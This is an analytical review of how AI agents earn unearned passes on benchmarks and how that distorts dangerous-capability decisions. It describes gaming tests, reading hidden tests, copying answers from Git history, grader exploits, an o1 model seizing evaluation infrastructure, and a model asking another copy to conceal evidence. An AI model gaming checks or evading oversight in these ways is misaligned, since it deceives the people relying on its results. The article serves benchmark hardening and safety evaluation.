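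ImpossibleBench is also a good way to test judge models, because the right label for every pass is known. Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 caught 86% to 89% of the cheating runs on LiveCodeBench, but only 42% to 65% on SWE-bench, where the code is more complex. Claude Opus 4 accepted the backward-compatibility explanation.

### Hidden tests, fewer retries and clearer rules

*ImpossibleBench* also measured how much several changes to the set-up reduce cheating. All the rates below are for conflicting tasks.

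| Change | Benchmark | Model | Cheating before | Cheating after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter instructions | LiveCodeBench | GPT-5 | 92% | 1% |
| Stricter instructions | SWE-bench | GPT-5 | 66% | 54% |
| Stricter instructions | SWE-bench | Claude Opus 4.1 | 55% | 50% |
| Option to stop and call for a person | SWE-bench | GPT-5 | 54% | 9% |
| Option to stop and call for a person | SWE-bench | o3 | 49% | 12% |
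| One submission, not up to ten | SWE-bench | average of all models | 38% | 33% |

Hiding the tests reduced cheating on SWE-bench to almost nothing, but it also lowered scores on the original, solvable tasks. Programmers can usually see a project's tests, so hiding them puts an agent at an unusual disadvantage. Making the tests read-only stopped agents from editing them and restored scores on the original tasks, though agents could still write code to fit the tests. For coding tasks, CAISI suggests a compromise in which the agent sees some tests and the evaluator withholds others that check different values.

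Hidden tests don't help if they are weak. In KernelBench, the task is to write fast code for graphics processors. KernelBench tests this code on arrays of random numbers that always have the same shape and memory layout. Zhu and colleagues estimate that this inflates the share of solutions counted as correct by 31 percentage points.

Allowing only one submission helped little. It reduced cheating by 5 percentage points but also reduced honest passes on the original tasks from 83% to 80%, and people at work can usually try again after a failed test. Letting the agent ask for a human seems a better tradeoff, since an employee can also report that a task makes no sense, but this had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1.

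Instructions are easy to change, but their effect is unpredictable. Strict wording nearly eliminated GPT-5's cheating on LiveCodeBench, but with the same wording o3 still cheated on 33% of the tasks. *BAITBENCH*, which plants optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, found that a rule about valid solutions reduced shortcut-taking by only 6 percentage points, from a rate above 50%. DeepSeek V4 Pro's rate was 8 points higher with the rule than without it.

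Clear rules are still useful because they establish what the evaluator will count as success. CAISI found that its own rules had been too loose on Cybench, where it hadn't told models that they couldn't look up flags or walkthroughs. They had been too strict on CVE-Bench, where it had forbidden models to look up any further details of the vulnerability, although it considered it reasonable to download the target's source code, as a human researcher would. In its new CVE-Bench prompt, CAISI allows this but forbids looking up analyses or exploit code. It also tells agents that they will fail if they cause the required effect without using the given vulnerability.

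CAISI recommends stating only the rules that the evaluator intends to enforce, so that a model doesn't gain by ignoring them. People can find violations in the traces and discard those runs if there are few, or add a judge model to the scoring if violations are common. Clearer prompts also reduced false alarms from CAISI's reviewer models.

### Keeping graders and answers out of reach

SWE-bench runs its tests in a container that the agent's patch can affect, and accepts the reported results. Wang and colleagues, who built the benchmark-auditing system BenchJack, showed that adding a nine-line file to the repository could make almost every task pass. Better tests wouldn't have prevented this, because the file changes the reported results.

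A check is harder to cheat when the grader runs somewhere the agent can't modify and only the files the task asks for are copied over. Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, automatically separated the graders this way for 102 Terminal Bench tasks. They then told Claude Opus 5 to pass without doing the work. It succeeded in 69.9% of attempts with the original graders and 30.1% with separate ones. But when Opus 5 could read the grader's code, separation hardly mattered, and it succeeded in 96.1% of attempts. A separate grader can still accept bad work submitted in the right files.

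Separation can also cause a check to reject valid solutions. In one task, a proposed repair accepted all 11 stored solutions but didn't copy a file that a new, equally good solution needed. Some tasks can't be graded from the files at all. One asks the agent to overwrite a file several times before deleting it, but inside the container the result looks the same as an ordinary deletion.

Evaluators also have to keep the agent away from existing answers. CAISI now runs coding evaluations fully offline. For hacking evaluations, it lets agents install software and visit a list of approved sites, because it had seen agents legitimately use documentation and a database of factored numbers. These limits make the test less realistic, and CAISI acknowledges that some tasks need full internet access to show the best an agent can do in practice. Removing a project's later history affects realism less,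 since a programmer fixing an open bug wouldn't have it. Cursor also removed the earlier history, which programmers do use.

### The Agentic Benchmark Checklist and CVE-Bench

Zhu and colleagues turned their two validity conditions into a list of more than 40 items, the Agentic Benchmark Checklist. It has three parts:

- **Task validity.** Has the designer cut the agent off from the answers, cleared out data from earlier tasks, and shown with a working solution that the task is possible?
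- **Outcome validity.** The questions depend on the type of check. For substring matching, they include whether an agent can pass by listing every answer. For unit tests, they include whether anyone has measured how much of the code the tests cover.
- **Reporting.** Do the designers disclose known flaws, estimate their effect, and publish statistical uncertainty and the scores of simple baselines?

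A benchmark gets one point for each item it satisfies. Zhu and colleagues assessed ten benchmarks. None met every reporting item, and eight lacked any acknowledgment of weaknesses in their design. The points don't show how much a benchmark inflates agents' scores, because a missing confidence interval counts as much as an answer file that the agent can open.

Zhu and colleagues then used the checklist to revise CVE-Bench and found two serious faults. One was in the check for an attack in which the hacker works out a database's contents from how long it takes to respond. The check looked for a delay command in the database's log, but a command can appear there without having run. Correcting this lowered the measured success rate by 32.5 percentage points.

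The other attack makes the target contact a forbidden server. In trial runs, agents passed this part every time, which is a warning sign according to the checklist. They could contact the server themselves, without attacking the target. Blocking this direct contact lowered success by 10 points.

Zhu and colleagues report that the checklist reduced overestimation by 33 percentage points, which appears to be the 32.5 from the first repair, rounded up. CVE-Bench has 40 tasks, so the two repairs would correspond to about 13 and 4 tasks. In CAISI's logs, some agents overwhelmed a server by cruder means. They would still have passed after both repairs, because they did cause the effect that the check tested for.

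### ExploitGym's two-stage rule

To reject a pass earned without the capability being tested, a check has to cover how the agent got its result. ExploitGym gives the agent a real vulnerability and an input that triggers it, and asks for a working attack. The agent passes only if it submits the flag and a judge model, after reading the trace and the attack files, concludes that the attack used the given vulnerability.

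Wang and colleagues, a different group from BenchJack's, report both counts. These are the results for the four models with the most flags:

| Model | Flags captured | Successes | Share of flags that count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 226 | 157 | 69.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 210 | 120 | 56.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 65 | 54 | 83.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36 | 15 | 41.7% |

The second stage widens Mythos Preview's lead over GPT-5.5 from 8% on flags to 31% on successes. It also makes the check less realistic, because attackers will use whichever flaw is easiest.

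The two judges, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, were tested on 58 traces that two of the researchers had labelled. GPT-5.5 matched every human label, and Claude Opus 4.6 made two mistakes, both times crediting an attack on an unrelated bug. When both judges scored the 313 flags from five of the models, they agreed on 294, and people decided the other 19.

However, only the Claude judge scored the runs for Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6. In the labelled sample, it wrongly accepted 2 of 28 attacks on unrelated bugs. At that rate, about five of Mythos Preview's 157 successes would be wrong, which is too few to change its lead. But this estimate is based on only two errors, and a future agent might describe its attacks in ways that mislead a judge more often.

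CAISI's reviewer models became much more reliable when they could see the intended solution, and CAISI encourages designers to supply solutions in a standard format. But solution files can leak, so CAISI suggests releasing them only on request. ExploitGym doesn't have a known working attack for every task. This leaves fewer solutions to leak, but nobody knows how many of its 898 tasks can be solved, so a low score is hard to interpret.

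### Searching for flaws before any agent is scored

Trace audits can find only the shortcuts that agents have already taken. BenchJack looks for shortcuts in advance. It maps how a benchmark runs and grades its tasks, searches for eight known types of flaw, and then writes an attack. It got near-perfect scores on nine of ten benchmarks without doing the tasks. Across the ten benchmarks it reported 219 distinct flaws, most of which affected either a single task or the whole benchmark.

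Wang and colleagues also had a coding agent repair the benchmarks, then ran BenchJack again. The original attacks almost never worked after the repairs, but BenchJack often found new ones, and only four repairs cut the share of exploitable tasks by more than half. Where the agent and the grader shared an environment, patching the code didn't fix the underlying design. On four benchmarks with better designs, three rounds of attack and repair brought the exploitable share from nearly 100% to below 10%. The share reached zero on WebArena and OSWorld, though this means only that BenchJack found no more exploits.

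To find out how many tasks needed repair, Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, gave three frontier models 1,968 command-line tasks from five benchmarks and told them to pass without doing the work. The models couldn't see the graders' code. At least one model succeeded on each of 323 tasks (16%). This figure measures how often cheating was possible, not how often agents cheat without being told to.

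The later paper by Zeng and colleagues reports 409 exploitable tasks out of 1,860 (22%). It counts 47 of the 89 tasks in Terminal Bench 2.0 as exploitable, up from 13 in the earlier paper. Both papers report 3,632 exploiting traces, so the increase probably comes from a different way of counting tasks that appear in several benchmarks. Until someone explains the difference, the share for Terminal Bench 2.0 could be from 15% to 53%.

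Both papers use a repair loop with three roles. A "hacker" model tries to pass the check without doing the task, a "fixer" changes the check to reject what the hacker did, and a "solver" confirms that an honest attempt can still pass. The loop then repeats with the repaired check.

Zhong and colleagues' results on KernelBench show why the solver is necessary. To save effort, they tested repairs on a single reference solution instead of using a solver. The loop reduced the success rate of publicly known exploits from 62% to 0%, but the final check also rejected every honest solution by Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7. Another round of changes relaxed the excessive restrictions and restored nearly all the honest passes while still blocking the exploits. On Terminal Bench, where a model acted as solver, the success rate of attacks by Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 39% to 17%, but its honest pass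 rate also fell, from 76% to 65%.

Zeng and colleagues reduced this loss by replaying stored honest solutions, reviewing each repair and requiring a new honest attempt. The table shows results for Claude Opus 5, which is stronger than the models that made the repairs.

| | Terminal Bench | SETA | KernelBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks that succeed, original grader | 69.9% | 90.1% | 93.1% |
| With a separate grader | 30.1% | 62.8% | 3.1% |
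| After repeated repairs | 12.1% | 35.1% | 0% |
| After repairs, attacker sees the grader's code | 63.1% | 74.2% | 81.1% |
| Honest attempts that pass, before repairs | 93.1% | 95.3% | 98.7% |
| Honest attempts that pass, after repairs | 91.2% | 90.3% | 98.1% |

SETA is a large set of automatically generated command-line tasks. Its honest pass rate fell by 5 points for Opus 5 and 8 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, so the extra safeguards didn't prevent such drops everywhere. The fourth row shows that an agent that can find and read the grader still exploits it most of the time, which is a concern for benchmarks with public code. Even so, Terminal Bench's maintainers have adopted an earlier version of the loop to look for exploits.

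Auto Benchmark Audit looks for a wider range of faults, including those that make good agents fail. It uses a model to read each task's instructions, environment and grading code. In *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) used it on 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks, many of them ordinary question sets. The audit reported a major fault in 25.7% of all tasks, 20.6% of agent and tool-use tasks, and 14.1% of coding tasks.

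The audit was tested against 21 faults that the maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2 had fixed independently. It found 14 of them, and 58% of its reports matched a fix. Some of the other reports were real faults that the maintainers had missed, but the 25.7% figure probably includes a fair number of false alarms. Dropping the flagged tasks raised average scores by 9.9% on SWE-bench Verified and 9.6% on Terminal-Bench 2. An evaluator who repairs only the faults that help agents will therefore make scores too low.

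### Three repairs at Scale AI

Luo and colleagues instead started with passes that their trace audit had flagged as questionable, then repaired the tasks that produced them. They describe three cases.

In one SWE-Bench Pro task, the agent copied the official fix from the Git history. A new prompt or grader would have left the fix there, so the researchers had to change the environment. They removed the later commits from the history. The agent's recorded command for copying the fix then no longer worked, and new runs passed without copying it. The task's settings also contained a reference to the fix, but deleting it would not have helped because the software never used that field.

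The second case is the robot task from Agents' Last Exam. Each of the three models had found the published description in a different online repository. Blocking only those addresses would have left others open, so the researchers blocked all external access. Only one of nine new attempts passed, in which Claude Fable 5 worked out the robot's joints from the supplied 3D shapes. Without that pass, nobody could have known whether the task was hard or impossible. Luo and colleagues don't consider a repaired task ready for use until an agent has passed it honestly.

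The third case, also from SWE-Bench Pro, shows why repeating the old exploit isn't enough to verify a repair. An early repair blocked the Git command that had revealed a hidden test, and a replay of the recorded run confirmed that the command failed. But a readable copy of the test remained elsewhere in the environment, and an agent read it in one of seven new attempts. After the researchers deleted the copy and ran the task again, no agent reached the test and one passed honestly.

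A replay repeats the same commands, so finding another route to the same answer requires running new agents, and enough of them. If each attempt has a one-in-seven chance of finding a leftover copy of the answer, there is a 54% chance that four attempts will all miss it, and it takes 20 attempts to bring that chance below 5%. Luo and colleagues therefore claim only that no agent reached the answers in the attempts they ran.

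### Maintenance and comparability with old scores

Luo and colleagues conclude that benchmarks need continual maintenance, because gaps that were once harmless become exploitable as agents improve. But every repair makes new scores harder to compare with old ones. If a model scores lower on a repaired benchmark than its predecessor did on the original, the old score may have been inflated, the new check may reject more good work, or the model may be worse.

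Leaving a benchmark unchanged doesn't keep its scores comparable. Zhu and colleagues found that 13 of 46 browser tasks in OSWorld had broken because the live websites they used had changed, which lowered one agent's score on those 46 tasks by 28 points. Frozen copies of the websites would have prevented this, but agents would then be tested on an increasingly outdated web. Even a frozen benchmark can favour whichever model is best at exploiting it, as Fable 5's violation rate on SWE-Bench Pro suggests.

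Repairing an evaluation can make new results harder to compare with old ones, depending on what the repair changes. If it changes only the check, evaluators can apply the new check to stored results, as Song and colleagues did for robots and Zhong and colleagues did for KernelBench. If it blocks the agent's access to the network or the project history, evaluators have to rerun the older models, because the agent would have behaved differently without access to the answer. Some of those models may no longer be available.

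Numbered versions make this manageable, provided that evaluators run a few of the same models on both the old and new versions. They also need to publish the test conditions. CAISI learned that it had been running SWE-bench Verified with internet access while others ran it without only by reading the traces those others had posted. Public traces also let outsiders check how much the Git history leak had affected SWE-bench's leaderboard.

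A repaired benchmark is better for judging what a current agent can do, even if its scores can't be compared with last year's. Comparability matters more for measuring trends, but a trend isn't worth much effort to preserve if the scores behind it reflect both skill and access to answers.

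## Effects on dangerous-capability thresholds

Unearned passes matter most when a developer uses test results to decide how dangerous a model is. The largest AI companies have policies, called safety frameworks, that name dangerous abilities and set out the stronger safeguards a model needs once it reaches a certain level of ability, called a capability threshold. Two of these abilities, carrying out cyberattacks and automating AI research, involve long sequences of actions, so developers test for them partly by giving agents tasks and counting passes.

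### What the thresholds require

Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI rates models as High or Critical, the highest level, in several categories of risk. In the system card for GPT-5.6, a report on the model's safety tests, OpenAI treats all three versions (Sol, Terra and Luna) as High in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk. It places all three below Critical in cybersecurity and below High in AI self-improvement, the category for models that could speed up or take over AI research. OpenAI gave the same High ratings to the versions of Sol and Luna that it released in August 2026, and again placed both below High in self-improvement.

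Sol and Terra were not rated Critical because, in testing, they couldn't attack well-defended targets from start to finish on their own, although they could find vulnerabilities and produce pieces of exploits.

Anthropic defines its threshold for AI research by the pace of progress rather than by a test score. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, summarises the July 2026 version of Anthropic's policy as two conditions. Anthropic must observe or expect overall capabilities to be improving twice as fast as in the fastest sustained period before AI contributed much to the research. It must also be plausible that AI's research work, and not just more computing power or other inputs, explains the increase. Anthropic said in the filing for its share sale that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, and Cotra thinks it already has.

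If a model fails a fair test that is easier than the real dangerous task, that is good evidence that it can't do the real task. OpenAI's decision on the Critical threshold is an example of using tests to rule out an ability. Passing such a test is much weaker evidence that the model can do the real task, because a real target may be harder.

False credit and wrongful rejection have opposite effects on a decision to rule out a dangerous capability. Suppose a developer clears any model that passes fewer than 20% of a set of hard hacking tasks, a hypothetical cut-off. A model that truly solves 18% would score about 22% if the check wrongly credited 5% of its failures, so the developer would apply safeguards the rule didn't require. A model that truly solves 24% would score about 19% if the check wrongly rejected a fifth of its correct solutions, and the developer would clear it by mistake. Most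 of the faults described so far raise scores, which is the safer direction here, but correcting a score can lower it too far.

### How evaluators fit a time horizon

Time horizons are the clearest example of how much the correction matters. A time horizon measures how long the tasks take a skilled person, not how long the agent can work unattended. METR estimates time horizons for most leading models and uses them as evidence about whether a model could automate AI research.

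METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure:

1. Skilled people attempt each task, and the geometric mean of their successful times becomes the task's length. Where METR lacks reliable times, it uses expert estimates or times from its own quality tests.
2. The agent makes six independent runs at each of more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.
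3. Language models, keyword searches and people flag runs that may have gamed the check. Several human reviewers then examine the flagged runs and change the scores where necessary.
4. METR fits an S-shaped logistic curve to the results and finds the task length at which the predicted chance of success is 50%.

If $t$ is the length of a task and $h$ is the time horizon, the curve is

$$p(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta\log_2(h/t)}}$$

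where $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls each time the task length doubles. When $t=h$, the logarithm is zero and $p$ is one half. Rearranging gives a straight line:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}=\beta\log_2\frac{h}{t}$$

The left-hand side is called the log-odds. It is zero at 50%, positive above that and negative below it.

Suppose an agent succeeds on 60% of tasks that take a person 8 hours and 20% of tasks that take 32 hours. The log-odds are 0.405 and −1.386. They fall by 1.79 over two doublings of length, so $\beta$ is about 0.90. Falling from 0.405 to zero takes 0.45 of a doubling, so the time horizon is $8\times2^{0.45}$, or about 11 hours.

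Now suppose that three more of every ten runs at 32 hours got the right result through a shortcut. The estimate depends on how the evaluator treats those runs:

| Treatment of the shortcut runs at 32 hours | Success at 32 hours | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures | 20% | 11 hours |
| Dropped | 29% (2 of 7) | 12 hours |
| Counted as successes | 50% | 32 hours |
| Counted as successes, with one more in every 20 runs | 55% | about 125 hours |
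| Counted as successes, with two more in every 20 runs | 60% | none |

In the last row, the agent does equally well on 8-hour and 32-hour tasks, so the line is flat and never reaches 50%. When the line is nearly flat, a small change in the success rate has a large effect on the estimate. Going from 50% to 55% at 32 hours almost quadruples the estimate and makes it an extrapolation far beyond any task the agent attempted.

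The 80% success horizon moves the other way, falling in this example from about 3 hours 45 minutes to 17 minutes when the shortcut runs count as successes. The fitted line is flatter but passes through the same point at 8 hours, so predicted success rises more slowly as tasks get shorter. A real fit would include many short tasks, which would prevent most of this drop. Still, if a new model has a much longer 50% horizon but a shorter 80% horizon than its predecessor, false credit on long tasks is one possible explanation.

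Time horizons are sensitive to false credit because there are few long tasks. *How to game the METR plot* points out that METR's original 2025 set had only 14 tasks estimated at 1 to 4 hours, the range in which leading models were then improving. Wrongly crediting every run on one of them would have raised the success rate in that range by 7 percentage points. METR has since enlarged the set, but it still describes measurements above 16 hours as unreliable. Its earlier *Progress Report* found cheating in at least 16% of apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours, so false credit is common where the time-horizon estimate is most sensitive to it.

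Other researchers have questioned the two measurements behind the curve. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) refitted results from 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty for the models was almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes of human time and close to a straight line elsewhere. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although each is a tenfold increase.

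The human times are uncertain too. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, estimates that a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would raise or lower horizons by a factor of 2.3. Accounting for failed human attempts would raise horizons by 28% to 47%. These errors are serious for anyone interested in one model's exact horizon, but small compared with the effect of shortcuts on METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol.

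### Three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, METR reported that it had detected a higher rate of cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol on its software tasks than in any public model it had tested in the same simple agent harness. METR counts a run as cheating if the model improves its result by exploiting a bug in the environment or using a strategy the task forbids. In one task, Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

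| Treatment of cheating runs | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures, METR's standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Dropped | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | over 270 hours | not reported |

Dropping the runs made little difference in the worked example, where seven of every ten runs remained at 32 hours. For Sol, it left no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. With little data to constrain the curve at long task lengths, the upper limit reached 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work.

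The highest time-horizon estimate is at least 24 times the lowest. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the time horizon of leading models has been doubling roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate, a factor of 24 is about 16 months of progress. Sampling error is also large, with the standard method's interval spanning a factor of eight, but the treatment of cheating affects the estimate more.

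METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It still concluded that Sol couldn't fully automate AI research and didn't reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement. It based this on other benchmark scores that OpenAI shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities, which together suggested that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models.

Both kinds of evidence have weaknesses. The other benchmarks may contain unearned passes of their own, and the scores came from the company under evaluation. The trend is a reasonable guide to what a typical new model can do, but a threshold evaluation exists partly to notice a model that departs from the trend. (OpenAI also had to approve METR's text. METR says it made no changes to its conclusions or tone as a result.)

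The conclusion still seems right, because running an AI research programme requires much more than completing self-contained software tasks. METR warns that even an accurate eight-hour horizon wouldn't mean that an agent could do eight hours of an experienced employee's work. METR's tasks have clear instructions and results that a program can check, whereas much real work has neither. So a true horizon of 71 hours, or even 270, wouldn't by itself show that Sol had crossed the Critical threshold.

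Time horizons were easier to use when models were further from the limit of what the test could measure. In its evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, released in November 2025, METR estimated a horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range from 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. It judged the model a low-risk, incremental improvement that fitted the existing trend. The top of that range was low enough for an evaluator to be fairly confident without resolving every doubtful run. Sol's standard interval ends at 40 hours, well past the point where METR considers its tasks reliable.

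The way gamed runs are counted can change how models rank. METR added GPT-5.4 to its public chart in April 2026. According to a report on gentic.news, the model's time horizon is about 5.7 hours if gamed runs count as failures and 13 hours if they count as successes. Claude Opus 4.6, at roughly 12 hours, is far ahead of GPT-5.4 on the first figure and slightly behind on the second, though a fair comparison on the second basis would also count any gamed runs by Opus as successes. The GPT-5.4 figures also call for some caution because the article wrongly describes a time horizon as how long a model can operate on its own.

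### Other evidence about automated AI research

In METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Faisal describes two main changes to the tasks. METR added some that would take people far longer than its earlier ones, and others that depend on judgement and have no answer a program can check.

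In one of the judgement tasks, models designed AI evaluations for METR's own research, and METR's staff scored the designs. None was good enough for METR to use, although Claude Opus 5.5 came close. But models such as GPT-6 Astra could now complete checkable tasks that take a person about a week.

Human scoring should prevent many of the shortcuts seen with Sol, because it leaves no scoring program for an agent to game. A reviewer may still give false credit to a design that looks impressive but fails in use. Human scoring is also slow, and there are only a few judgement tasks so far. For most of the longer tasks, METR estimates how long people would take without having anyone complete them, so even a legitimate pass has an uncertain place on the curve.

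METR has also begun to rely more on what developers tell it. In its pre-release evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic included in the model's system card, METR found the model substantially more capable than Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable results. METR (2026) says it based this finding mainly on one task, the Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, along with a questionnaire and an interview with an Anthropic researcher. (A NanoGPT speedrun is an attempt to train a small language model as fast as possible.) METR thought it unlikely that Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research, but was uncertain.

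With only one main task, a false result can't be averaged out, so a careful review of that task's runs matters more than it would in a set of a hundred tasks. The agent can't game the questionnaire and interview, but their accuracy depends on the developer's knowledge and candour.

METR had much greater access for its assessment of how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. But *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could help its competitors. METR notes that much of this evidence had more than one plausible interpretation. Readers can see METR's main conclusions about risk, but they can't check most of the reasoning.

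Cotra reports that, on an internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, Anthropic's models improved about twice as fast between October 2025 and October 2026 as in the previous twelve months. The index combines scores from many benchmarks, so unearned passes could affect it. They could distort estimates of how fast models are improving even if they had little effect on how the models rank.

Suppose the true time horizon of a developer's models doubles each year, from 4 hours to 8 and then to 16. If shortcuts inflate only the newest model's result, from 16 hours to 32, the horizon appears to double once in the first year and twice in the second. Progress seems to have doubled in speed, which is the increase Anthropic uses as its threshold. If a later model stops taking shortcuts, progress then appears to slow or stop.

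An error that affects every model equally wouldn't distort the measured rate of progress. That is why ErnestScribbler's corrections to the human times can change individual horizons a lot while changing the doubling time by less than 10%. But shortcut rates vary between models. Luo and colleagues found that the violation rate on SWE-Bench Pro rose sharply from Claude Opus 4.7 to Fable 5 and fell again with Fable 5.1. This pattern would look like a jump in progress followed by a slowdown.

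There is no public evidence that this happened to Anthropic's index. METR also had other reasons to believe progress had accelerated, and a broad index is less vulnerable than a single coding benchmark. Anthropic could largely settle the question by recalculating the index from audited scores or leaving out the benchmarks with the highest rates of unearned passes.

### Which direction of error is worse

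A developer that applies safeguards too early may delay a release, refuse legitimate requests from security researchers, or spend months protecting a model that didn't need it. Applying them too late can be worse, because people may already have used the model to cause harm.

Let $q$ be the probability that a model has the dangerous ability, $C$ the cost of unnecessary safeguards and $L$ the cost of leaving a dangerous model without them. Applying safeguards has the lower expected cost when

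$$q>\frac{C}{C+L}$$

If a missed danger does 20 times as much harm as a false alarm, safeguards are worthwhile once $q$ passes about 5%. On that assumption, a developer with an ambiguous score should usually apply safeguards first and investigate afterwards. This ratio varies by threshold. At the highest level, a developer might have to stop developing a model altogether, so a false alarm would do far more harm and the developer would need better evidence.

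Recoding shortcut runs as failures is a poor default for ruling out danger. On SWE-Bench Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 scores about 32% after recoding, compared with 73% in Cursor's restricted rerun. If SWE-Bench Pro were a dangerous-capability test with a cut-off of 50%, the model would fall below the cut-off after recoding, even though it scored above it in the rerun.

Counting cheating runs first as failures and then as successes gives a lower and an upper score. If a rerun closed the shortcuts and changed nothing else, each of those runs would either succeed or fail, so the true result should lie between the two scores. A developer should use the upper score to rule out an ability and the lower score to claim that a model has it. If both scores fall on the same side of the threshold, how the cheating runs are counted doesn't affect the decision.

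For Sol, the range was 11.3 to more than 270 hours, too wide to be much use. Closing the shortcuts and rerunning the decisive tasks would narrow it. At six runs per task, ten long tasks would need only 60 runs, though repairing the tasks could take longer than running the agent. People should also read the new traces, as AISI does before it publishes capability results.

Both figures in this range count undetected cheating as success, so even the lower one can be too high. METR is somewhat reassured by how openly Sol misbehaved, because it suggests that OpenAI would also notice more serious problems. METR would worry more about a future model that showed much less misbehaviour, since the model might have learned to hide it. Some of the incidents OpenAI reported to METR already involved attempts to get another copy of the model to conceal evidence. A fall in detected cheating is therefore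 reassuring only if auditors have also tested how much cheating they miss.

False credit raises scores, but it can also lead evaluators to clear a dangerous model. Developers and evaluators often judge a new model by comparing it with an older one they have already cleared. If shortcuts inflated the older model's score, a much more capable successor can appear only slightly better. Someone checking SWE-Bench Pro's official scores for a dangerous increase would have seen a decline from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1, even though the newer model passed far more tasks without a confirmed violation.

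Rankings can also mislead. The order of the models in Milner and colleagues' study changed under stricter scoring, so an evaluator with time to study only the top two in depth might have chosen the wrong ones.

Evaluators who know that a test gives a lot of false credit may also dismiss a sudden improvement as more gaming. The improvement will sometimes be real, and if they discount it without reading the traces, they would underestimate the agent's capabilities when accuracy matters most.

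### Whether the shortcut is itself the dangerous skill

Some shortcuts require more alarming abilities than the task they replace. The best-known example comes from OpenAI's 2024 tests of an early version of its o1 model. In one hacking challenge, the target had failed to start because of a fault in the test system. The model scanned the network and found a management interface that the evaluators had left open by mistake. It used this interface to launch a new copy of the target with a command that printed the flag.

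A strict audit would reject this run because the model never carried out the intended attack. But the model had explored an unfamiliar system, worked out why its target was missing, and taken control of infrastructure it had not been given, all of which are useful skills for a real attacker. If a threshold is supposed to detect dangerous ability, recording such a run as a failure can seem perverse. Sol's exploits against hidden tests raise the same issue in a software evaluation.

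A run that passes by using a shortcut is evidence of an ability, but not necessarily the one the score represents. An interface left open by accident may be much easier to exploit than the flaw in the original challenge. If a person needs 30 hours to do a task properly and 20 minutes to use a shortcut, an agent that uses the shortcut has shown that it can do a 20-minute task. Counting the run as a 30-hour success records it at the wrong task length on the time-horizon curve.

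If ten tasks run in the same faulty environment, an agent can pass them all with one trick, and the score will count one skill as ten separate successes. Some shortcuts show almost no dangerous skill. Nearly anyone can download a published solution, so a rule that credited every shortcut would mix trivial lookups with real intrusions.

Recording only a failure would also lose important information. The theft of ExploitGym solutions from Hugging Face is better evidence of the risk of real cyberattacks than another captured flag would be, because the company's systems weren't part of the exercise. The evaluator should score the original challenge as unsolved, describe the intrusion separately, and consider it when deciding whether the model has reached a cyber threshold.

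A single incident can show that an agent did something once, but not how reliably it can do it or how hard it was. Measuring these requires a separate test of the shortcut. Evaluators could build environments with planted weaknesses of varying difficulty, measure how long skilled people take to find them, and tell the agent that its task is to escape. Another version would give the agent ordinary work in the same environments and record whether it tries to escape anyway.

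The first version measures ability, much as Zhong and colleagues did when they told models to pass command-line tasks without doing the work. The second measures inclination, which a capability score isn't designed to capture. METR concentrated on capability in its evaluation of Sol because it thinks current models' limited capability does more than their alignment to limit the most serious risks. It expects alignment to matter more as models improve, and an agent's willingness to take forbidden shortcuts would then be important evidence even when the shortcuts are easy.
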